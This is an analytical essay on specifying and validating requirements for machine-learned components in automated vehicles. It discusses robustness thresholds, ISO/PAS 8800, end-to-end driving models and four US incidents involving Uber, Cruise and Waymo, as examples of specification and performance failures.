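Δv, the measure of visual change, is set to 0 if people cannot see the change or if it improves the image. Experiments with people showed how large Δv can become before they start making mistakes, and for frost the limit was 0.84. The resulting requirement is that a component be at least as accurate on frosted images up to that limit as on the originals. Under a second type of requirement, the component only has to keep giving the same answers, right or wrong, and the limit for frost was 0.91.

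Hu and colleagues asked about 2,000 people to recognise cars in images altered in eight ways, including blur, frost and changes in brightness. They then checked 13 existing image classifiers and found weaknesses that other methods had missed. Those methods mostly test changes that people can hardly see, whereas real weather changes an image a great deal.

This gives engineers a testable number with a reason behind it, which most perception requirements lack. But the formal requirement is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because it compares the component only with its own performance on the original images. A detector that finds 3 of the 15 wheelchair users in clear images and 3 in frosted ones passes because its performance has not dropped. To catch the omission, the team would also have to compare the detector with people on the clear images, as the check with fresh annotators does.

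Human vision is also a modest standard at night, when people regularly fail to see pedestrians. A car with laser sensors might reasonably have to do better. The experiments covered only still images of cars, so they provide no limits for pedestrians or moving scenes.

### Working back from failures, and down from the vehicle

REAL, a framework by Bennaceur and colleagues, instead starts from failures in a simulator, such as the braking system's collisions with children. This would help in the wheelchair example, because a simulated collision with a wheelchair user counts as a failure even if the labelling rules don't class that person as a pedestrian, although somebody still has to include a wheelchair user in the simulation.

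Engineers group the failures by *obstacle*, meaning a condition that prevents the system from meeting the requirement. In the braking experiments, the obstacles were the small apparent size of children, poor contrast with the background, and fog. Engineers can then compare repairs:

| Repair | Result in the simulator |
|---|---|
| Use a larger detector | 17% better on a general accuracy measure, but the car still braked too late at short distances |
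| Retrain on 50 labelled failures | Almost no improvement |
| Retrain on 1,000 labelled examples of children | Successful braking in fog rose from 0% to 100% |
| Start braking at 30% confidence and brake fully above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |

Bennaceur and colleagues attribute the late braking to the larger detector being slower, but it took only 1.6 milliseconds longer per image. A car at 50 km/h travels about 2 centimetres in that time, so something else probably contributed. The fog result is also uncertain. The original fog test had only five runs per pedestrian type, and if the repeat had five as well, the true success rate could be as low as about 50%.

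The last repair could protect people whom the labels omit, even before anyone corrects the labels. A detector that has learned to ignore wheelchair users may still detect something with low confidence, and the car could slow down on that weak evidence. It would probably also brake more often when nothing is there.

The car industry's main guidance on learned components is ISO/PAS 8800, which supplements ISO 21448 and the older standard on faults, ISO 26262. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), it recommends deriving a component's safety requirements from sources including the functions it must perform, the vehicle's safety requirements that apply to it, a definition of the inputs it may receive, and weaknesses found in operation. A good definition of the inputs would mention wheelchair users. If it left them out, developers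 could add them after a near miss on the road.

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) rates ISO/PAS 8800 as the most comprehensive guidance on the risks of machine learning, but concludes that existing standards do not fully cover the limitations of neural networks. The larger gap for validation is in the work that precedes the component's development. In *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), Nolte, Salem and colleagues point out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes a team has already written the requirements for the whole system. It demands traceability from those to the component's requirements but offers no specific method for achieving it. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) similarly objects that the guidance assumes somebody has already translated the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the component, which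 has not happened for Level 3 systems.

In the wheelchair example, "person" became "pedestrian" at this step, when the component's requirement was derived from the vehicle's. A team could follow the rest of the guidance carefully and still build a detector that recognizes people on foot very well but may miss people in wheelchairs.

ISO/PAS 8800 is guidance, so there is no single test of whether it works. One published application, *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), uses it for a component that estimates how much charge is left in a car's battery. This is a useful trial of the process, but the component doesn't detect pedestrians, so the trial doesn't show how well the process addresses missed detections.

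Nolte and colleagues also warn against blaming AI for every difficulty, because a conventional program on an open road would also face unforeseen people and situations. Learned components differ in that they depend on labels and on how well the data cover the possible inputs. Forgetting wheelchair users is an ordinary omission, but annotators then repeat it in thousands of images.

### Whether data can repair a poor specification

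One objection is that training data can fill gaps in the specification. A street recording contains wheelchair users, fallen cyclists and people carrying ladders, whether or not an engineer thought of them. A learned component may therefore learn what the specification left out, as the ADS did when it learned from careful drivers to give cyclists room. Even the badly trained detector found three of the wheelchair users.

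The interviews offer some support. One engineer told Habibullah and colleagues that a team can derive high-level requirements from a database of real scenarios. Another expected to begin with rough requirements and discover through road tests exactly how the car should behave. An engineer interviewed by Heyn and colleagues used the model's uncertainty to decide which images to collect next. If the detector's uncertainty is high for people with ladders, the team can collect more images of them without having listed ladders in advance.

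This last method can fail when the labels are at fault. The detector has been trained to treat wheelchair users as background, so it may report with high confidence that nobody is there, in which case the team will not collect more images of them.

Data can show that a situation exists but not what the right answer is. One interviewee's annotators had to label whether each vehicle was in the car's own lane, but they could not agree which lane was the car's own in the middle of a lane change. More images of lane changes would not settle this, because somebody has to define the label. Bennaceur and colleagues similarly use software to group failures into patterns, but leave people to judge whether a failure is acceptable and whether to change the requirement.

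This reply is weaker for collisions, which anyone can recognise without a document. But anyone who decides whether a reflection, a half-hidden torso or a person in a wheelchair belongs in the class "pedestrian" is making a choice about requirements, even if they are an annotator with only a few seconds to decide.

### Driving models with few internal requirements

An *end-to-end* driving model is a single learned system that turns sensor data into a planned path, or directly into steering and braking. It may have no separate pedestrian detector, in which case a requirement to find 98% of pedestrians has no component to apply to. Engineers then lose many of the smaller requirements they would normally verify one at a time.

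Saeeda and Abraham report that requirements written for older designs can conflict with end-to-end models, and that companies often change the design before they revise the requirements. Their evidence on this point is thin, because the interviewee they quote wants to abandon older architectures but does not mention end-to-end models.

These models reduce the danger in one respect. If engineers train a model on recordings of human driving, nobody has to draw boxes around road users, so wheelchair users can't be left out at that step. The model can learn to slow down for them from the human drivers who did.

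But the team still chooses which recordings to use and how to score the result. Suppose it measures how far the model's planned path is from the human driver's path in 10,000 test recordings, 10 of which include a wheelchair user. The paths differ by 3 metres in those 10 recordings and by 0.3 metres in the rest. The average is 0.303 metres, almost the same as the 0.3 metres the model would score if it drove equally well around everyone. The human drivers may also have passed some wheelchair users too closely, and a model that copied them would then get a perfect score.

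Engineers can still test the whole car, for example by staging an encounter with a dummy in a wheelchair and measuring how much room the car leaves. Because there are no internal requirements to check, a larger share of the evidence has to come from tests like this, so it matters more whether the requirements for the whole vehicle cover the right people and situations.

Failures are also harder to explain with an end-to-end model. If a car with a separate detector hits the dummy, engineers can look up whether the detector registered a person. An end-to-end model may have no such record unless its designers added an output for detected objects. Even with separate modules, one engineer in the Swedish interviews found it hard to tell which module had caused a problem. Without separate modules, a team may know that the car fails around wheelchair users but not whether to change the recordings,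 the scoring or the sensors.

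## What four road cases show about requirements

After a road incident, outsiders can usually find out what the car did, often from video, but seldom what its designers specified. The car may have followed a bad requirement, its sensors or software may have failed to meet a good one, or its human supervisors may have made a mistake. Four American cases involve all of these causes in different combinations.

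Most of the official evidence comes from two federal agencies. NHTSA oversees recalls and can enforce safety rules. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the causes of accidents and recommends changes, but cannot enforce them.

### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian outside a crosswalk

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 45 miles an hour, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

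People who cross a road need drivers not to hit them, wherever they cross. Under Arizona law, pedestrians outside a crosswalk must give way to traffic, but drivers must still take care to avoid hitting any pedestrian on any road.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out the unusual amount of detail that Uber gave investigators about its design. The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then assigned most objects a likely goal, such as following their lane, and predicted each object's path from that goal and its earlier positions.

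A pedestrian away from a crosswalk received no goal. The software could still predict a crossing from the person's movement, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Whenever the classification changed, it ignored the object's earlier positions and started again. This is what it recorded before the crash:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
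| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

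The sequence of positions showed something moving steadily across the road, but the software kept discarding that sequence and recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

The design then delayed the braking. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held back the brakes for one second without alerting the operator. Uber wanted to prevent violent braking for false alarms, and expected the operator to deal with real emergencies. If the permitted braking could not prevent a collision after that second, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to soften the impact. The car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

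The delay probably mattered less than the limit on how quickly braking could build up. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from her when the one-second pause began. If it had started braking then, it would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum braking permitted, and would still have hit her at about 35 miles an hour. Uber later raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³. With that limit and no pause, the car would have hit her at about 23 miles an hour.

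Uber had also switched off the emergency braking Volvo had built into the car, because the two systems' radars interfered with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between their commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming perfect sensors. The emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

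In the NTSB's account, the crash was mainly an operational failure. The agency gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors.

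The specified behaviour was also flawed. The NTSB wrote that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", although Uber already knew about them. Its operators reported meeting them occasionally, and their training prepared them for it. The fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, but those trips alone did not correct the omission. A designer could have found it without a crash by asking the operators what happened on the road, which supports the case for disciplined requirements work.

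However, the missing requirement may not have caused the crash by itself, and adding it alone may not have prevented the crash. The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, so a rule that gave pedestrians the goal of crossing would not have applied to her. A perfect classifier might have saved her even under the faulty design, because the software could then have predicted her path from her movement. The unstable classification was a performance insufficiency, and it became far more dangerous because the software discarded her earlier positions, which was an insufficiency of specification.

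After the crash, Uber changed its software to allow for people crossing anywhere, keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and brake without the pause. In a simulation of the crash with software from September 2018, the car recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and braked in time. But the simulation tested the changes together, so it does not show which of them would have been enough.

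### San Francisco, 2023: pulling over after a collision

In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the next lane, in front of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. According to Autoblog (2023), the robotaxi could not stop in time and also hit her. It then pulled over, as programmed, dragging her 20 feet.

Cruise intended its car to perform a manoeuvre to minimise "safety risks and other disruption to the extent possible after a collision", according to its description in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*. Cruise specified this behaviour with a different danger in mind from that of someone lying under the car, who needs it to stay still.

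Pulling over is a sensible aim, since San Francisco's firefighters had complained about robotaxis that stopped and blocked traffic, but it harms anyone under the car.

Cruise's account of the defect suggests that it already wanted its cars to stay still after some collisions, so it may not simply have forgotten about people under the car. NHTSA quotes Cruise as saying that the software might pull over "instead of remaining stationary when a pullover is not the desired post-collision response", for example after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground. The engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise commissioned to investigate, found that the software had mistaken this collision for a side impact. Choosing the wrong response because of a misread collision is a performance insufficiency.

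The specification was still partly at fault, because it allowed the car to move based on that reading. The designers could have required the car to stay still after any crash that might involve a person until separate evidence showed that nobody was under it. A false alarm would then have left the car standing in traffic for a while, which is usually much less serious than dragging someone. The case is best described as a weak collision detector combined with a specification that relied on it too much.

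Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 systems and estimates that all of them had the defect. The recalled software dates from October 2021 to October 2023. Few collisions leave a person lying in front of a robotaxi, and a fleet can drive for a long time with a defect if the condition that triggers it is this rare.

### Waymo and the school buses, 2025: two reasonable rules

Children need other vehicles to stay out of their path until everyone has crossed, as in the invented school-bus example. All 50 states require drivers to stop, and Texas also requires them to remain stopped.

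On 22 September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta came out of a side street and stopped beside a school bus whose red lights were flashing. It then drove round the front of the bus and down the other side, close to children getting off. NHTSA learned of this from the media and opened an investigation in October. NHTSA noted in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that the fleet drove about two million miles a week, and judged that similar incidents had very probably happened before.

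NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation for recalling the software of 3,067 vehicles in December. The software included features that kept the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. When the car was stopped for a school bus, the software could determine that the car might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and move it on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

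The conflict resembles INCOSE's example of a traffic signal that must give pedestrians time to cross and also limit how long drivers wait. Giving way to buses and staying still while children cross are both good rules, and a reviewer who compared each with the need behind it would probably approve both. The mistake was in the priority between them, so somebody had to consider the rules together in the case of a stopped school bus to find it.

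According to Waymo, the features that kept the car out of the way had been there for some time but caused this behaviour only after a software release dated 20 August 2025. That release changed how the software predicted other road users' actions. A team could have tested the new predictions thoroughly in ordinary traffic and found them better than the old ones, but the harm arose because another part of the software acted on them.

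Going by Waymo's own account of it, this defect is the clearest insufficiency of specification in the four cases. Someone could instead call it a performance insufficiency, because the software wrongly predicted that the car was in the way. But a car can be in the way of a school bus and still have to stay where it is. Waymo's repair reflects this by changing the priority, so that the car should remain stationary even if the software determines that it is blocking somebody.

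Waymo's monitoring worked fairly well at first. Waymo traces the defect to an event on 22 September in which a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then drove on. In October, its engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. Waymo finished installing the repair on 17 November, eight weeks after the first event. During those weeks, police or school authorities issued 12 citations that Waymo linked to the defect.

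### After the repair, 2025 and 2026

The violations continued, and by 1 December 2025 the Austin school district had recorded 20 incidents since the start of the school year, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while children got on and off buses, and told CBS News that the company refused. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, had also asked Waymo whether it would stop driving at those times and whether it planned a recall.

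An incident in January 2026 had, at least in part, a different cause from the recalled defect. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin, the first vehicle to do so. Its software sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", although the bus had its lights flashing and its stop arms out, and the car drove past the bus.

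The assistant's answer was an operational failure, but the designers had also chosen to let a single answer release a car that had already stopped correctly. They could have required a second check or made the car wait until the bus moved away. Whether that choice was a flaw in the requirements depends on what Waymo expected of its assistants and how often they make mistakes. Almost six weeks earlier, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) had asked the company for its criteria for when the software or a remote assistant may decide to pass a stopped bus. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

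Other incidents may have had other causes. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases in Atlanta since May. If the first of them happened in May, the August release cannot have caused it. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that Waymo also met the Austin district in December to discuss collecting data on the buses' light patterns. That would make sense if the cars sometimes had trouble recognising the lights, which would be a performance insufficiency. Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that outsiders cannot tell whether the violations were an old problem or a new one, but that Waymo must know.

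On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 vehicles to examine whether a recall had solved the problem. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's reason, that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that one of them, on 25 March 2026, is also part of the NTSB's investigation.

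A successful validation can leave a safety need unmet if the requirement it tests is too narrow. Waymo told NHTSA that it installed the repair "following successful validation", but the recall report does not describe the trials. If the company checked only that cars no longer moved off to get out of a bus's way, the validation may have been sound. But the children need the car to stay put even when it has a badly chosen priority, meets an unfamiliar light pattern or gets wrong guidance from an assistant in Michigan.

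Waymo says in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) that it has greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March 2026. This is compatible with NHTSA's count, since most of the later incidents could have happened between November and March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but schools close for the summer, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it. The bus in the January incident had cameras that photograph passing cars, but a similar violation beside a bus without them could easily go unrecorded.

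Waymo also maintains that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, and it may be right. Five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January, and School Bus Fleet reports that the Austin district recorded thousands of violations that school year, the vast majority by human drivers. But Austin has far more human drivers, so a fair comparison would also need to account for how many stopped buses each group encountered.

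In a statement quoted by Education Week (2026), Waymo says only that its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. If that means 2,000, they would have met about 30,000 in the 15 weeks before December. The two school districts had reported 26 violations by then, which would put the fleet's success rate at 99.91%, or somewhat lower with unreported violations. The fleet would therefore have met the invented requirement to stop properly in 99.9% of encounters, even though parents and two federal agencies found its behaviour unacceptable. Fleet crash rates would not have revealed the problem either, because Waymo reported no collisions in these incidents.

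### Santa Monica, 2026: how slowly to drive near a school

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a 9-year-old girl got out of a car near her school in Santa Monica, California, and hurried across the street between stopped vehicles. A Waymo robotaxi with nobody inside hit her. She had minor injuries and walked to the kerb.

The girl needed passing cars to go slowly enough to stop when a child appeared without warning. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that the robotaxi was traveling at 17 miles an hour in a school zone with a limit of 25. The limit had been 15 about 40 feet before the point of impact. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school.

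In defense of its software, Waymo says that the car detected the girl immediately and braked to below 6 miles an hour before hitting her (Insurance Journal, *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School*, 2026). In Waymo's model, an attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 miles an hour.

That is good evidence about braking, if the model is right, and a much slower impact is a real benefit to the child. But the comparison starts when the girl appears, with both drivers already travelling at the same speed, so it can't show whether that speed was too high. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) raises the question of whether the car showed "appropriate caution" given the time of day and the children nearby. The agency also wants to examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave in and around school zones.

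A lower approach speed could have made a large difference. With constant braking, the distance a car needs to slow down is proportional to the difference between the squares of its starting and final speeds. Slowing from 17 to 6 miles an hour takes 17² − 6² = 253 units of distance, and stopping from 15 takes 15² = 225. So if the robotaxi had approached at 15 miles an hour and started braking at the same point, it would have stopped just short of the girl. The human driver in Waymo's model would still have hit her, at about 11 miles an hour. This calculation is rough because a slower car would also have arrived slightly later, when the girl was somewhere else.

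At 17 miles an hour, the car covered those 40 feet in 1.6 seconds. A requirement to obey the posted limit would have allowed it to speed up at the sign, though the danger from children crossing was much the same on both sides of the sign. The "careful and competent" driver of British law might have continued at 15 or less, or might have thought 17 slow enough because it was well below the limit and the morning was clear and dry.

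The two agencies also describe the scene differently. In a summary written within days, NHTSA said the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB later used video and said she got out of the fifth car in a queue waiting at a stop sign. The difference matters for a requirement because parents commonly let children out of queued cars near a school, and a designer could expect it.

The NTSB's preliminary account does not establish the cause. If investigators find that Waymo specified only that the car must obey the posted limit, there would be a good argument that the specification was insufficient. If Waymo specified a slower approach but the software failed to recognise the conditions, the problem would be performance. The car may also have behaved as well as anyone could reasonably ask, and some risk may remain whenever cars drive past a school.

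### Why it is hard to blame the requirements

Companies rarely publish their requirements. Tempe is the best documented of the four cases because Uber gave the NTSB its design and the car's data, and the NTSB published much of both. For Cruise and Waymo, the public knows about the specified behaviour mostly from recall reports, in which a company describes its own defect after the event. An accurate report can still leave out the requirement that the designers worked from. Even NHTSA had to ask Waymo when its cars may pass a stopped school bus. The text of the public copy of Waymo's reply about Santa Monica includes NHTSA's questions but not the answers.

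Hindsight is also a problem here, as it was with the problem reports at Ericsson. The requirement that the ADS shall not move the vehicle while a person is under it is easy to write after the San Francisco incident, but a reasonable team might not have written it beforehand. A fairer test is whether the team had the information it needed to write the requirement before the incident.

By that test, the omission in Tempe was avoidable, since Uber was already training its operators to expect people outside crosswalks. Waymo could probably have avoided the conflict at the school buses too, because the law established which rule had to take priority. The Cruise case is harder to judge, because a car that has just hit a pedestrian obviously has one close by, but the designers would have had to imagine that the software might misread the collision. In Santa Monica, children near a school were foreseeable,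 and the dispute is over how much slower a car should go because of them.

Investigators could also ask whether the harm would have occurred if every component had met its specification. Salem and colleagues separate the two rounds of their risk analysis in essentially this way. The question works well for Waymo's recalled defect, where the specified priorities were at fault, but less well where a weak component and a poor specification combine, as in Uber's case. Uber's unstable classifier was a technical weakness in a component. But engineers knew that classifiers make mistakes, so the specification for the whole car was also inadequate, because it let one mistake erase an object's history. Since both descriptions are correct, a company can choose the one that suits it.

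These four cases cannot show how often requirements are to blame, because they were chosen for their bearing on requirements. They became public through a death, an injury or children in danger, and all happened in the United States, where federal agencies publish a good deal about such events. Less dramatic incidents might have different causes. Uber's test fleet had 37 other crashes and incidents in self-driving mode in the 18 months before the Tempe crash. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car, and in two a passing pedestrian vandalised it. Most of these look like other people's mistakes, but 25 were rear-end collisions, and a flawed requirement may also have contributed to any that happened because the car braked in a way no human driver would expect.
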